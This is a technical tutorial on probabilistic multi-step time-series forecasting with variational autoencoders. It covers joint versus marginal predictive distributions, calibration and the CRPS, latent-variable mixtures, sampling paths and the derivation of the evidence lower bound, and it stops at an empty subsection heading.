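# Probabilistic Multi-Step Time-Series Forecasting with Variational Autoencoders

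## The task: a probability distribution over the next H values

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as hourly electricity demand, daily sales of a product or the flow of a river. Forecasting uses the past of a series to infer its future values. A point forecast gives one number for each future moment. *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) defines a probabilistic forecast as a probability distribution over the future quantities or events of interest. People who act on forecasts often need the distribution because errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. For example, a grid operator with too little reserve risks a blackout, which is worse than the fuel wasted by holding too much. The variational autoencoder (VAE) is one of several machine learning methods for building such a distribution. It is a neural network that draws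 a random vector and combines it with the recent past of the series to produce one possible future. The forecast is the collection of futures produced by many draws.

Some notation makes the task exact. Let $x$ be the history: the past values on which the forecast depends, plus any covariates that the forecaster already knows for the coming period, such as the day of the week. Let the horizon $H$ be the number of future steps, and let $y = (y_1, \dots, y_H)$ be the values at those steps. The task is to estimate the predictive distribution

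$$p(y_1, \dots, y_H \mid x),$$

which is the joint distribution of all $H$ values given the history.

Training data come from sliding a window along the record. A year of hourly readings has 8,760 values, which yield 8,569 overlapping pairs of history and future when the history is a week (168 values) and the horizon is a day (24 values). Each history has only one observed future, so a model has to infer the distribution from many similar histories, and evaluating the forecast means comparing a whole distribution with a single outcome.

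The term "probabilistic forecasting" covers more than this task. *Beyond Point Forecasts*, a survey by Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026), applies it both to models that estimate a separate distribution for each future step and to models that estimate one joint distribution over the whole horizon.

### A three-step example

Take a series in which each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus fresh noise:

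$$y_t = 0.8\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

Suppose a series follows a first-order autoregression with independent noise terms, and each step multiplies its expected value by 0.8. The series fluctuates around zero in the long run, so if the last observed value is 10, it should decline. For $H = 3$, the means are 8, 6.4 and 5.12.

Uncertainty builds up along the way. The variance of $y_1$ is 1, from a single noise term. The next value inherits 0.8 times the noise in $y_1$ and adds its own, so its variance is $0.8^2 \times 1 + 1 = 1.64$. The same rule gives $0.64 \times 1.64 + 1 \approx 2.05$ for $y_3$. Inherited noise also ties the steps together. When $y_1$ comes out one unit too high, $y_2$ is on average 0.8 too high, so the covariance of steps 1 and 2 is 0.8. For steps 1 and 3 it is $0.8^2 = 0.64$, and for steps 2 and 3 it is $0.8 \times 1.64 =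 1.312$. Everything here is a sum of normal variables, so these numbers fix the whole predictive distribution, a three-dimensional normal with

$$\text{mean } (8,\; 6.4,\; 5.12), \qquad \text{covariance } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.64 \\ 0.8 & 1.64 & 1.312 \\ 0.64 & 1.312 & 2.05 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A sample path is one complete future drawn from that distribution. With noise draws of 0.5, −1.2 and 0.3, the path is 8.5, then $0.8 \times 8.5 - 1.2 = 5.6$, then $0.8 \times 5.6 + 0.3 = 4.78$. New noise draws give a different path, and with a few thousand paths we can answer most questions about the future by counting. For example, the probability that the three values add up to more than 25 is roughly the share of paths whose total exceeds 25.

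The point forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the list of means, which falls smoothly from 8 to 5.12. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, stress that such a line is not a draw from the predictive distribution. Averaging at each step cancels the short-term wobble, which differs from path to path, and keeps the slow decline that all paths share, so the line is smoother than the futures it summarises. This is correct for a mean and misleads only when somebody reads the line as a scenario. In the example, the line never drops below 5, but $y_3$ has a 47% chance of doing so.

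Quantiles describe the spread of the forecast at each step. The $q$-quantile of a distribution is the value below which the outcome falls with probability $q$, so the 95% quantile of $y_1$ is $8 + 1.645 \approx 9.64$. A prediction interval lies between two quantiles. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles give the central 95% interval, which runs from 6.04 to 9.96 for $y_1$ and from 2.31 to 7.93 for $y_3$, where more noise has accumulated. Each interval covers only its own step, so the probability that a path stays inside all three is below 95%, though above the 86% ($0.95^3$) that independent steps would give. A band that contains the entire path with 95% probability must be wider than these intervals.

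### What the separate steps leave out

The marginal distribution of a step is the distribution of that step's value alone. In the example, the marginals are normal with means 8, 6.4 and 5.12 and variances 1, 1.64 and 2.05. A model that outputs only the $H$ marginals leaves out the covariances between steps, which matter for questions that involve more than one step.

Suppose that $y$ measures daily electricity demand above its seasonal norm, and that a utility must buy the extra fuel for all three days at once. The expected total is 19.52 whatever the dependence between days. The variance of the total is the sum of the variances plus twice the sum of the covariances, $4.69 + 2 \times 2.752 = 10.19$, so the standard deviation is 3.19. Someone who has only the marginals may treat the days as independent and get a standard deviation of 2.17. The 95% quantile of the total is then 23.1 instead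 of 24.8. A utility that buys enough fuel for 23.1 runs short about 13% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

If the utility instead adds up the three daily 95% quantiles, it gets 25.6. The total exceeds this sum only 2.8% of the time, so the utility buys more fuel than it intended. The sum would equal the total's 95% quantile only if the days were comonotone, meaning that on every path each day falls at the same quantile of its own distribution.

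| Dependence between the steps | Standard deviation of the total | 95% bound on the total | How often the true total exceeds the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the actual series | 3.19 | 24.8 | 5% |
| Independent | 2.17 | 23.1 | 13% |
| Lockstep | 3.71 | 25.6 | 2.8% |

The marginals are the same in every row of the table.

Assuming independence can also make a forecast too wide. The covariance enters the variance of the change from day 1 to day 2 with a minus sign, so the true standard deviation of the change is 1.02, while assuming independence gives 1.62. Paths assembled from independent days are too jagged, lack persistence, and have totals that vary too little. The probability that all three days are above their medians is 28% in the actual series but 12.5% under independence, which matters to anyone worried about a long spell of high demand.

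The same is true of other distributions. By Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution can be split into its marginals and a copula, a function that describes only the dependence between the variables. Infinitely many copulas fit the same marginals. Perez-Diaz and colleagues use this to prove that for any continuous marginals over two or more steps, at least two joint distributions share those marginals but give different probabilities for path-dependent events, such as a total passing a limit. More accurate single-step forecasts cannot remove this ambiguity, so the dependence has to come from an assumption or from a model of the whole path. By contrast, anyone who has sample paths can get the marginal of step 3 by taking the third value of each path.

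Many strong forecasters still predict only the marginal distribution of each step. *PathFM* (Yao, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that most leading pretrained models output quantiles for each step and leave the dependence between steps unspecified, although cumulative demand, peak load and the time of a threshold crossing all depend on it. There are practical reasons for this. Chronos, a forecaster pretrained on a large collection of series, originally generated sample paths, but its successors Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 produce quantiles. Perez-Diaz and colleagues recount that the developers reported better accuracy and much faster inference. Marginals are also enough for the many decisions that concern only one step. For example, a manufacturer who wants an alarm on a furnace needs an interval for the temperature at each minute, not the correlation between minutes.

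### Two ways to write the joint distribution

The chain rule of probability breaks the joint distribution into one-step pieces:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_H \mid x) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} p(y_h \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{h-1}).$$

The identity is exact for every distribution. It replaces one $H$-dimensional distribution with $H$ one-dimensional conditional distributions. In the example, each of these is normal with mean 0.8 times the previous value and variance 1. Nguyen and Quanz (2021), in *Temporal Latent Auto-Encoder*, start from this factorisation and note that it turns multi-step forecasting into rolling prediction, also called recursive forecasting, in which the output at one step becomes an input at the next. Koochali, Tahaei and colleagues (2024), in *VAEneu*, train a VAE to forecast a single step and reach longer horizons by feeding its forecasts back in.

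Feeding each sampled value back into the model produces paths that, over many repetitions, have the correct variances and covariances. For example, if the sampled value is 8.5, the next step has mean 6.8. Feeding back the mean, 8, every time would give the second step a fixed mean of 6.4 and a variance of 1 instead of the correct 1.64, and would remove the dependence between steps.

The other route is to model the vector $y$ directly. One pass then produces all $H$ values, which is one-shot forecasting. In the example a sampler can draw three independent standard normal numbers and compute

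$$\begin{aligned} y_1 &= 8 + \varepsilon_1,\\ y_2 &= 6.4 + 0.8\,\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2,\\ y_3 &= 5.12 + 0.64\,\varepsilon_1 + 0.8\,\varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_3. \end{aligned}$$

These paths have exactly the same distribution as the recursive ones. The dependence comes from reuse: $\varepsilon_1$ appears in all three lines.

The designers of a one-shot model have to build that reuse in. The online literature review *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* warns that models of this type assume independence between future steps unless the dependence is modeled explicitly. A full covariance matrix would model it, but the matrix grows with the square of the horizon. Three steps need six distinct variances and covariances. A horizon of 720, the longest in the usual long-range benchmarks, needs 259,560, and they would still describe only a normal distribution. Feeding the same few random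 numbers into every step is a much more compact way to make the steps vary together.

### Calibration and sharpness

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, set out the aim that much of the field has since adopted, which is to make predictive distributions as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that over many forecasts the outcome falls below the 90% quantile nine times in ten. Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are, and it depends only on the forecasts.

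Forecasters usually check calibration with the probability integral transform, the probability that a forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, the histogram of these probabilities across past forecasts is flat between 0 and 1. High ends mean that too many outcomes landed in the tails, so the distributions were too narrow.

Gneiting and colleagues showed with a simulation that a flat histogram does not prove a forecast is good. The simulation draws a number $\mu$ from a standard normal distribution 10,000 times, and each time draws the outcome from $\mathcal{N}(\mu, 1)$. An ideal forecaster sees $\mu$ and issues $\mathcal{N}(\mu, 1)$. A climatological forecaster, who has only the long-run record, issues $\mathcal{N}(0, 2)$ every time. Both produce flat histograms and differ only in sharpness. The central 90% interval is 3.29 wide for the ideal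 forecaster and 4.65 for the climatological one. Another forecaster picks at random among three flawed distributions, one centred half a unit too high, one half a unit too low and one too wide. Every one of these forecasts is wrong, but their errors offset each other across instances, so the histogram is essentially flat.

The autoregressive series also has a climatological forecast, $\mathcal{N}(0, 2.78)$, whose variance is the long-run variance of the series, $1/(1 - 0.64) \approx 2.78$. This forecast would be perfectly calibrated over the years if issued every day. But on a day when the last value is 10, it is still centered at 0, while the next value is likely to be near 8.

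Calibration also depends on the quantity being checked, so a forecast can be calibrated at every step but not for the total. A forecast that has the three marginals right but treats the steps as independent passes the histogram check at steps 1, 2 and 3, but its 95% bound on the total fails 13% of the time.

### The continuous ranked probability score

Comparing models calls for one number that reflects calibration and sharpness together. The most common choice for a one-dimensional forecast is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let $F$ be the cumulative distribution function of the forecast, so that $F(u)$ is the forecast probability of an outcome no greater than $u$, and let $y$ here be the single value that occurred. Then

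$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(u) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le u\}\big)^2 \, du.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y \le u\}$ is 0 when $u$ is below the outcome $y$ and 1 otherwise. The score is the integral over all $u$ of the squared difference between the forecast curve and this step function. Lower is better, and the score has the same unit as the series.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give an equivalent form that suits models which produce samples:

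$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The expression takes the average distance from the draws to the outcome and subtracts half the average distance between two draws. With $M$ sampled values $x_1, \dots, x_M$, the documentation page scoringrules' *Ensemble forecasts* gives the version that a program computes, in which plain averages replace the expectations:

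$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} |x_i - y| - \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} |x_i - x_j|.$$

Suppose three samples for step 1 are 7, 8 and 9.5 and the outcome is 8.5. The samples' average distance to the outcome is 1.0 and the spread term is 0.56, so the CRPS is 0.44.

For a point forecast, all the draws coincide, so the spread term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error. Point and probabilistic forecasts can therefore be compared on the same scale. Without the spread term, a forecaster would get the best expected score by putting all the probability on the median, however uncertain the outcome.

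A score with no such loophole is called proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the property from the forecaster's side: if the outcome comes from the distribution $G$, issuing $G$ gives the best expected score. The score is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. For the CRPS the argument is short. Fix a threshold $u$. The forecast gives probability $F(u)$ to the event that the outcome is at most $u$, and the true probability is $G(u)$. The expected squared error at that threshold is

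$$\big(F(u) - G(u)\big)^2 + G(u)\big(1 - G(u)\big).$$

The forecast does not affect $G(u)(1 - G(u))$, and the squared difference is zero only when $F(u) = G(u)$. The CRPS adds these errors over all thresholds, so its expected value is lowest when $F$ and $G$ agree everywhere. The CRPS is strictly proper among distributions with a finite mean.

A calibrated normal forecast with standard deviation $\sigma$ has an expected CRPS of $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, which is 0.564 for the simulated ideal forecaster and 0.798 for the climatological one. Even the ideal forecaster scores above zero, because the outcome remains random. A point forecaster who sees $\mu$ and issues it as a single number has an expected absolute error of $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, also 0.798, so in this setting it scores no better than the climatological forecaster, which has no current information but states its uncertainty correctly.

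A proper score can still give only a small penalty to errors that matter in practice. For the three-day total, the correct distribution has an expected CRPS of 1.80 and the version that assumes independence has 1.86. The scores differ by about 3%, but the correct distribution's bound fails 5% of the time and the other's fails 13% of the time. Waghmare and Ziegel add that different proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data, so the choice of score should depend on how the forecast will be used. The CRPS does not measure dependence between steps when it is computed at each step and averaged over the horizon. Some scores evaluate whole paths, such as the energy score, which extends the CRPS to vectors. Models that forecast quantiles directly are trained with the pinball loss, which scores a single quantile and gives half the CRPS when integrated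 over all quantile levels.

### Randomness in the series and uncertainty about the model

The forecasts in the example used the exact coefficient, 0.8, so all their spread came from the noise terms, and no amount of data would remove it. In practice the coefficient is estimated, and an estimate from 144 observations of this series would have a standard error of about 0.05. Because the last value is as high as 10, an error of 0.05 in the coefficient moves the expected three-day total by roughly 2.3. Allowing for this uncertainty about the model raises the standard deviation of the total from 3.19 to about 3.9, though the increase shrinks as the number of observations grows.

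Some methods represent it explicitly. A Bayesian neural network, as Besher and colleagues describe it, puts a probability distribution over the network's weights $W$ and averages the forecasts over that distribution:

$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, W)\, p(W \mid \text{data})\, dW.$$

An ensemble does something similar more crudely, by training several networks separately and pooling their outputs. A standard VAE has one set of weights, fixed after training, and its random vector represents the variation among possible futures. Most other sampling-based forecasters work the same way. Drawing ten thousand paths instead of a hundred estimates the learned distribution more precisely, but it does not show whether that distribution is wrong for the given history. If the history is unlike anything in the training data, the intervals can be far too narrow without any sign of it in the samples.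 Perez-Diaz and colleagues advise checking how often outcomes fall inside the intervals on unseen data, since no model matches a real series exactly.

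## How a latent variable generates a distribution of futures

A conditional VAE generates a possible future in two random steps. It first draws the latent variable $z$, a vector of one to a few dozen numbers, from a distribution $p(z \mid x)$ called the prior, where $x$ is the history. A neural network called the decoder then takes $z$ and $x$ and outputs a distribution $p(y \mid z, x)$ over the $H$ future values, from which the model draws $y$. The dataset does not contain $z$, and nobody assigns meanings to its components in advance. In a demand forecast, one component might come to represent whether a cold spell arrives. After training, forecasting requires only the prior and the decoder.

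### An infinite mixture

Different values of $z$ lead to different distributions over the future, and the forecaster does not know which value applies. The predictive distribution is therefore the average over all of them, weighted by the prior:

$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid z, x)\, p(z \mid x)\, dz.$$

If $z$ had only three possible values and the decoder's output were always normal, the distribution of futures would be a mixture of three normal distributions. A continuous $z$ gives one component for every point in the latent space. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes the result as an infinite mixture, which can contain almost arbitrary dependence even when the prior and the decoder's output are both simple. A decoder that moves its mean with $z$ can produce several peaks, and one that changes only the variance produces heavier tails than a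 single normal distribution.

The prior can depend on the history $x$ or be fixed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Synergetic Learning of Heterogeneous Temporal Sequences for Multi-Horizon Probabilistic Forecasting*, forecast 24 hours from the previous week with a 50-dimensional $z$, and a network computes the prior's mean and variance from the history. Hsu, Gwak and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Streaming Flow*, use a standard normal prior for every history, so the history affects the forecast only through the decoder. In principle the choice matters little for generation, because a draw from a normal prior with mean $a(x)$ and standard deviation $b(x)$ is a standard normal draw, scaled and shifted, and a flexible decoder that sees $x$ can do the scaling and shifting itself.

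### Drawing sample paths

The decoder is a nonlinear network, so the integral rarely has a closed form. A forecaster can still draw from $p(y \mid x)$ without ever computing it:

1. Compute the prior's parameters from the history, or use the fixed prior.
2. Draw one vector $z^{(s)}$ from the prior.
3. Pass $z^{(s)}$ and $x$ through the decoder to get a mean and a variance for each future step.
4. Draw a path $y^{(s)}$ from the decoder's distribution, or leave out the noise and keep the decoder's mean as the path.
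5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $S$ paths.

If step 4 includes the noise, each round draws a pair $(z, y)$ from their joint distribution, so $y$ alone is a draw from the mixture.

Hsu and colleagues built a forecaster that draws $z$ once per path. It advances the series in small increments, adding each generated value to its history and keeping the same $z$ to the end. They tested it on the Rössler and Lorenz systems, two standard examples of chaotic dynamics, and hid one parameter of the equations from the model. The same history can therefore lead to quite different futures, and because the parameter stays constant along a trajectory, a single $z$ per path suits the problem well. They measured the error in the spread of the futures and report 1 for the corresponding model without $z$, which can produce only one trajectory. With $z$, the error fell to 0.36 on Rössler and 0.50 on Lorenz.

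### How the latent variable links the steps

Let $\mu(z)$ and $\Sigma(z)$ be the mean vector and covariance matrix of the decoder's distribution for a given $z$, with the history held fixed, and let $m$ be the average of $\mu(z)$ over the prior. The deviation of a path from $m$ has two parts, the decoder noise and the movement of the decoder's mean:

$$y - m = \big(y - \mu(z)\big) + \big(\mu(z) - m\big).$$

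The covariance of $y$ is the expected outer product of this vector with itself. The cross terms vanish, because for any fixed $z$ the decoder noise averages zero and $\mu(z) - m$ is a constant. This leaves the law of total covariance:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\Sigma(z)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}_z\big[\mu(z)\big].$$

The usual decoder adds independent noise at each step, so $\Sigma(z)$ is diagonal for every $z$ and its average is diagonal too. For two different steps $h$ and $k$, only the second term contributes:

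$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_h, y_k \mid x) = \mathrm{Cov}_z\big[\mu_h(z), \mu_k(z)\big].$$

Two future steps can therefore covary only if the same $z$ moves both of their means. Any other kind of dependence between them must also come through $z$. With independent noise the mixture is $\int \prod_h p(y_h \mid z, x)\, p(z \mid x)\, dz$, and if the decoder's output did not change with $z$, the product would come out of the integral, leaving the steps independent given the history. Under that assumption, the utility ran short of fuel 13% of the time.

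The three-step autoregressive series shows how much a single number can do. Let $z$, $\eta_1$ and $\eta_3$ be independent standard normal draws, with $z$ as the latent variable and the other two as decoder noise:

$$\begin{aligned} y_1 &= 8 + 0.625\,z + 0.781\,\eta_1,\\ y_2 &= 6.4 + 1.281\,z,\\ y_3 &= 5.12 + 1.025\,z + \eta_3. \end{aligned}$$

Apart from rounding, these equations reproduce the full covariance matrix of the series. For example, the covariance of steps 1 and 3 is $0.625 \times 1.025 \approx 0.64$. This works because $z$ is the standardised value of $y_2$, and in a first-order autoregression the values on either side of $y_2$ are independent once $y_2$ is known. In this example the decoder's mean is linear in $z$. The review *Dynamical Variational Autoencoders* (2020) describes the VAE decoder as a generalisation of probabilistic principal component analysis, a classical linear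 model, in which a nonlinear function replaces the linear one.

At longer horizons this series needs more than one number in $z$. A $z$ that contains every second future value would work, or 12 numbers for a 24-step horizon. *Discovering and decoding latent mean-field structure with variational autoencoders* (Biroli, Welling and Vitelli, 2026) gives a general bound. If the outputs are independent given $z$, then $z$ must carry at least as much information about the outputs as any one group of them carries about the rest. The paper shows that a VAE with a low-dimensional $z$ succeeds when a few shared quantities account for all the correlations, but fails on the two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets in which each interacts only with its neighbours. A long series with short memory resembles the grid, because the information that the odd steps share with the even steps grows with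 the horizon. A small $z$ should therefore suit movements that affect many steps together, such as a change of level, better than fluctuations that last a step or two.

Some decoders make the steps dependent in other ways. In the model of Li and colleagues, the decoder feeds each value it draws into the computation of the next, so the steps would be dependent even with $z$ held fixed. Other designs, developed for images, correlate the noise. *Training VAEs Under Structured Residuals* (2018) proposes a normal decoder with a full covariance matrix. Langley, Monteiro and colleagues (2022), in *Structured Uncertainty in the Observation Space of Variational Autoencoders*, write the matrix as $PP^\top + D$, where $D$ is diagonal and $P$ has few columns. For a horizon of 720 steps and five columns, the decoder would output 4,320 numbers for the covariance, instead of 259,560 for a full matrix. This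 is the same form as in the linear example above, since noise with covariance $PP^\top$ is a short random vector multiplied by $P$.

### Two regimes

The autoregressive series has a single typical future with variation around it. Suppose instead that a factory is closed and will either reopen tomorrow or stay shut for two more days. Its electricity demand, measured relative to the norm, will be $+1$ on both days or $-1$ on both days, with equal probability, plus independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 each day. The history is the same in both cases.

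The mean path is $(0, 0)$, which never happens. The marginal distributions are more informative, since each correctly puts half its probability near $+1$ and half near $-1$. But drawing the two days independently from them gives opposite signs half the time, as if the factory opened for one day only. A normal distribution with the correct mean, variance (1.01) and covariance (1) is also wrong, because it puts the first day's demand between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ on 38% of its paths, and the factory's demand is practically never in that range.

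A one-dimensional $z$ is enough to get this right. Draw $z$ from a standard normal distribution, let the decoder's mean be $(1, 1)$ if $z$ is positive and $(-1, -1)$ if it is negative, and add the noise. The total covariance is then

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{average decoder noise}} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{movement of the mean}}.$$

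The sign of $z$ supplies all of the dependence between the two days. It carries one bit, the minimum under the bound of Biroli and colleagues, because the first day's demand reveals the sign of the second day's.

A real decoder is a continuous function, so it can rise steeply from $-1$ to $1$ but cannot jump. If the mean on both days is $\tanh(50z)$, about 2.3% of the draws still land between $-0.9$ and $0.9$, and a gentler slope leaves more paths in the gap. Two peaks in the prior would remove the need for such a steep decoder. Biroli and colleagues trained a VAE on the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which every unit is $+1$ or $-1$ and interacts with all the others. Their prior depends on the temperature, just as a forecaster's prior depends on the history. At high temperatures, the learned distribution of the one-dimensional $z$ had one peak. Well below the critical temperature, it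 had two, matching the two directions in which the magnet can settle.

A discrete $z$ avoids the gap. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025) uses one to forecast vehicle movement. The history determines the probability of each value of $z$, and the decoder outputs a separate normal distribution for each value, so different values can represent different manoeuvres.

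The latent variable does not help if both regimes share the same values of $z$. Hsu and colleagues show that a decoder trained with squared error then outputs the average of all futures compatible with the history and $z$. For the factory, that average is again the impossible path $(0, 0)$.

### Reading a forecast off the samples

Sorting and counting the $S$ paths answers the common questions as follows.

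| Question | Calculation from $S$ paths |
|---|---|
| What is the median at step $h$? | Sort the $S$ values at step $h$ and take the middle one |
| What is the central 90% interval at step $h$? | Take the 5% and 95% points of the same sorted values |
| What is the 95% bound on the total? | Add up each path, sort the $S$ totals and take the 95% point |
| How likely is the series to exceed $c$ at some step? | Divide the number of paths whose largest value exceeds $c$ by $S$ |

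Questions about several steps require a calculation within each path before combining results across paths. In the factory example, the chance that demand exceeds 0.5 on at least one day is 50%, but combining the two marginals as if the days were independent gives 75%.

Perez-Diaz and colleagues also describe how to build a band that contains a whole path with 95% probability under the model's own distribution. Each step has a centre, such as the median of the samples, and a scale, such as their standard deviation. The method finds each path's largest distance from the centre at any step, measured in units of that step's scale. If $c$ is the 95% quantile of these largest distances, the band extends $c$ scales above and below the centre at every step. The band may contain real paths more or less often than 95% of the time.

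Medians and intervals can hide regimes that are visible in the sampled paths. In the factory example, the central 80% interval on each day runs from $-1.08$ to $1.08$, but nearly all of that range is empty. The sample median is close to $+1$ or $-1$, depending on which regime happened to receive more draws. A plot of twenty paths would show both regimes.

### How many samples

A finite number of paths adds sampling error of its own. If the true probability of an event is $p$, the share of $S$ independent paths on which it occurs has standard error

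$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{S}}.$$

For $p = 0.95$, the standard error is about 0.022 with 100 samples and 0.007 with 1,000. The same error applies to the probability level of a quantile read off the sorted samples. The outcome should exceed the 95% quantile 5% of the time, but when that quantile is estimated from 100 samples, the true exceedance probability could easily be anywhere from 1% to 9%. With 1,000 samples, the range is roughly 3.6% to 6.4%. A standard error of 0.01 requires 475 samples.

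Dividing the error by the probability density at the quantile converts it to the units of the series. For the 95% bound on the three-day demand total, 24.8, the standard error is about 0.67 with 100 paths and 0.21 with 1,000. Ignoring the dependence between days moved the bound by 1.7, so 100 paths are enough to detect a mistake of that size but not to estimate the bound precisely.

Rare events need more samples. An event with a probability of 1% does not occur at all in 37% of sets of 100 paths.

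Li and colleagues draw 1,000 paths for each forecast, and Koochali and colleagues use 1,000 samples per step to evaluate their model. If the decoder produces the whole horizon in one pass, extra samples add little time because a graphics processor can decode them in parallel. In *TARFVAE*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured 2.9 milliseconds for one 96-step path and 3.2 milliseconds for 200 paths.

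They also report that, on hourly readings from an electricity transformer, the average CRPS fell from 0.369 with 20 samples to 0.357 with 200, a drop of about 3%. This drop does not prove that the forecast distribution became more accurate. The formula that replaces expectations with plain averages counts each sample's zero distance to itself, which makes the spread term too small. For a calibrated forecast, using $M$ samples inflates the expected score by a fraction $1/M$, or 5% with 20 samples and 0.5% with 200. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same number of samples for each.

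### Decoder means or full samples

Forecasting methods differ in whether they include the decoder noise in step 4. Li and colleagues draw it at every step. Wei and colleagues assume decoder noise with a variance of 1 during training but output only the decoder's mean when they forecast, so all the variation between their paths comes from $z$. Nguyen and Quanz's model has no decoder noise. It adds normal noise in the latent space, and the decoder can turn that noise into a non-normal distribution over the outputs.

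In image generation, practitioners commonly use the decoder's full distribution to compute the training objective but output only its mean, because independent noise would make the images grainy. Langley and colleagues, who describe this practice, regard it as a way of hiding a poor choice of noise model. In a time series, independent noise can be realistic, since readings from a noisy meter do jump from one hour to the next. But if the real short-term movements persist for a few steps, paths sampled with independent noise are too jagged, and paths made of means alone are too smooth.

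Leaving out the decoder noise removes the first term of the total covariance and so narrows the forecast, by an amount that depends on the quantity being forecast. In the three-step example, the noise accounts for 61% of the variance at step 1 but only 16% of the variance of the three-step total, because independent errors partly cancel in a sum. The probability of crossing a threshold is much more sensitive to the noise. If the decoder's mean stays one unit below a limit for 24 hourly steps and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of at least one crossing is 42% with the noise included and zero without it.

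For a single step, there is a way to include the noise without drawing it. If the decoder's output is normal with standard deviation $\sigma_h$ at step $h$, the probability that $y_h$ is at most $u$ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \Phi\!\left(\frac{u - \mu_h(z^{(s)})}{\sigma_h(z^{(s)})}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The only sampling error left is the error from drawing $z$, so this estimate is at least as precise as counting the same number of noisy paths. The method also works for totals, because for a fixed $z$ the sum of independent normal values is normal. The chance of crossing a limit at some step is just as easy to compute when the noise is independent, since for a fixed $z$ the probability of staying below the limit throughout is the product of the probabilities at each step.

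## How the model is trained: the evidence lower bound

Training adjusts the networks' weights to make the futures in the training windows as probable as possible under the model. For one window, this means raising the log-likelihood $\log p(y \mid x)$, the logarithm of the mixture density at the future $y$ that followed the history $x$. The integral that defines this density rarely has a closed form, so training cannot maximise the log-likelihood directly. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, point out that the posterior $p(z \mid x, y)$, the distribution of $z$ given both the history and the future, is usually intractable too, which rules out the classical expectation–maximisation algorithm.

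Averaging the decoder's density at the observed $y$ over many draws of $z$ from the prior gives an unbiased estimate of $p(y \mid x)$, but nearly all the draws contribute almost nothing to it. Suppose $z$ has ten components with standard normal priors, and conditioning on the observed future narrows each to a standard deviation of 0.2 around zero. The chance that a prior draw lands within two of those standard deviations in every component is $0.31^{10}$, about one in 120,000. *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, 2014) reports the same problem with only two latent variables. In its plots of the posterior for images of handwritten digits, very few prior samples fall in the region with significant mass.

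A VAE gets around this by training a second network, the encoder, to propose values of $z$ that could have produced a given future. Kingma and Welling developed this method at about the same time as Rezende's group, and independently of them. Sohn, Yan and Lee (2015), in *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models*, extended it to outputs that depend on an input, which forecasting requires.

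### Deriving the bound

Let $q(z \mid x, y)$ be the encoder's distribution, for now any distribution over $z$. Bayes' rule gives, for every $z$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid z, x)\, p(z \mid x)}{p(z \mid x, y)}.$$

Take logarithms and average both sides over $z$ drawn from $q$. The left side does not contain $z$, so averaging leaves it alone:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(y \mid z, x) + \log p(z \mid x) - \log p(z \mid x, y)\big].$$

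Now add and subtract $\log q(z \mid x, y)$ inside the average and regroup. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q - \log p]$, so the result is

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(y \mid z, x)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, y) \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, y) \,\|\, p(z \mid x, y)\big)}_{\text{gap}}.$$

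The gap between the log-likelihood and the evidence lower bound (ELBO) is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood. This gap depends on the unknown posterior, but training does not require computing it, because the ELBO depends only on the prior, the encoder and the decoder. The ELBO's first part, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder assigns a high density to the true future for values of $z$ drawn from the encoder. The KL term lowers the ELBO as the encoder's distribution moves away from the prior.

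Training maximises the ELBO over all the weights at once. The encoder's weights do not appear in $\log p(y \mid x)$, so improving the encoder can only shrink the gap between the ELBO and $\log p(y \mid x)$, which pushes $q$ towards the true posterior. The decoder and the prior can raise the ELBO by making the data more likely or by making the true posterior easier for the encoder to match. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, note that the second effect keeps inference easy, but the model may learn a simpler representation than its networks could support.

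### A check in one dimension

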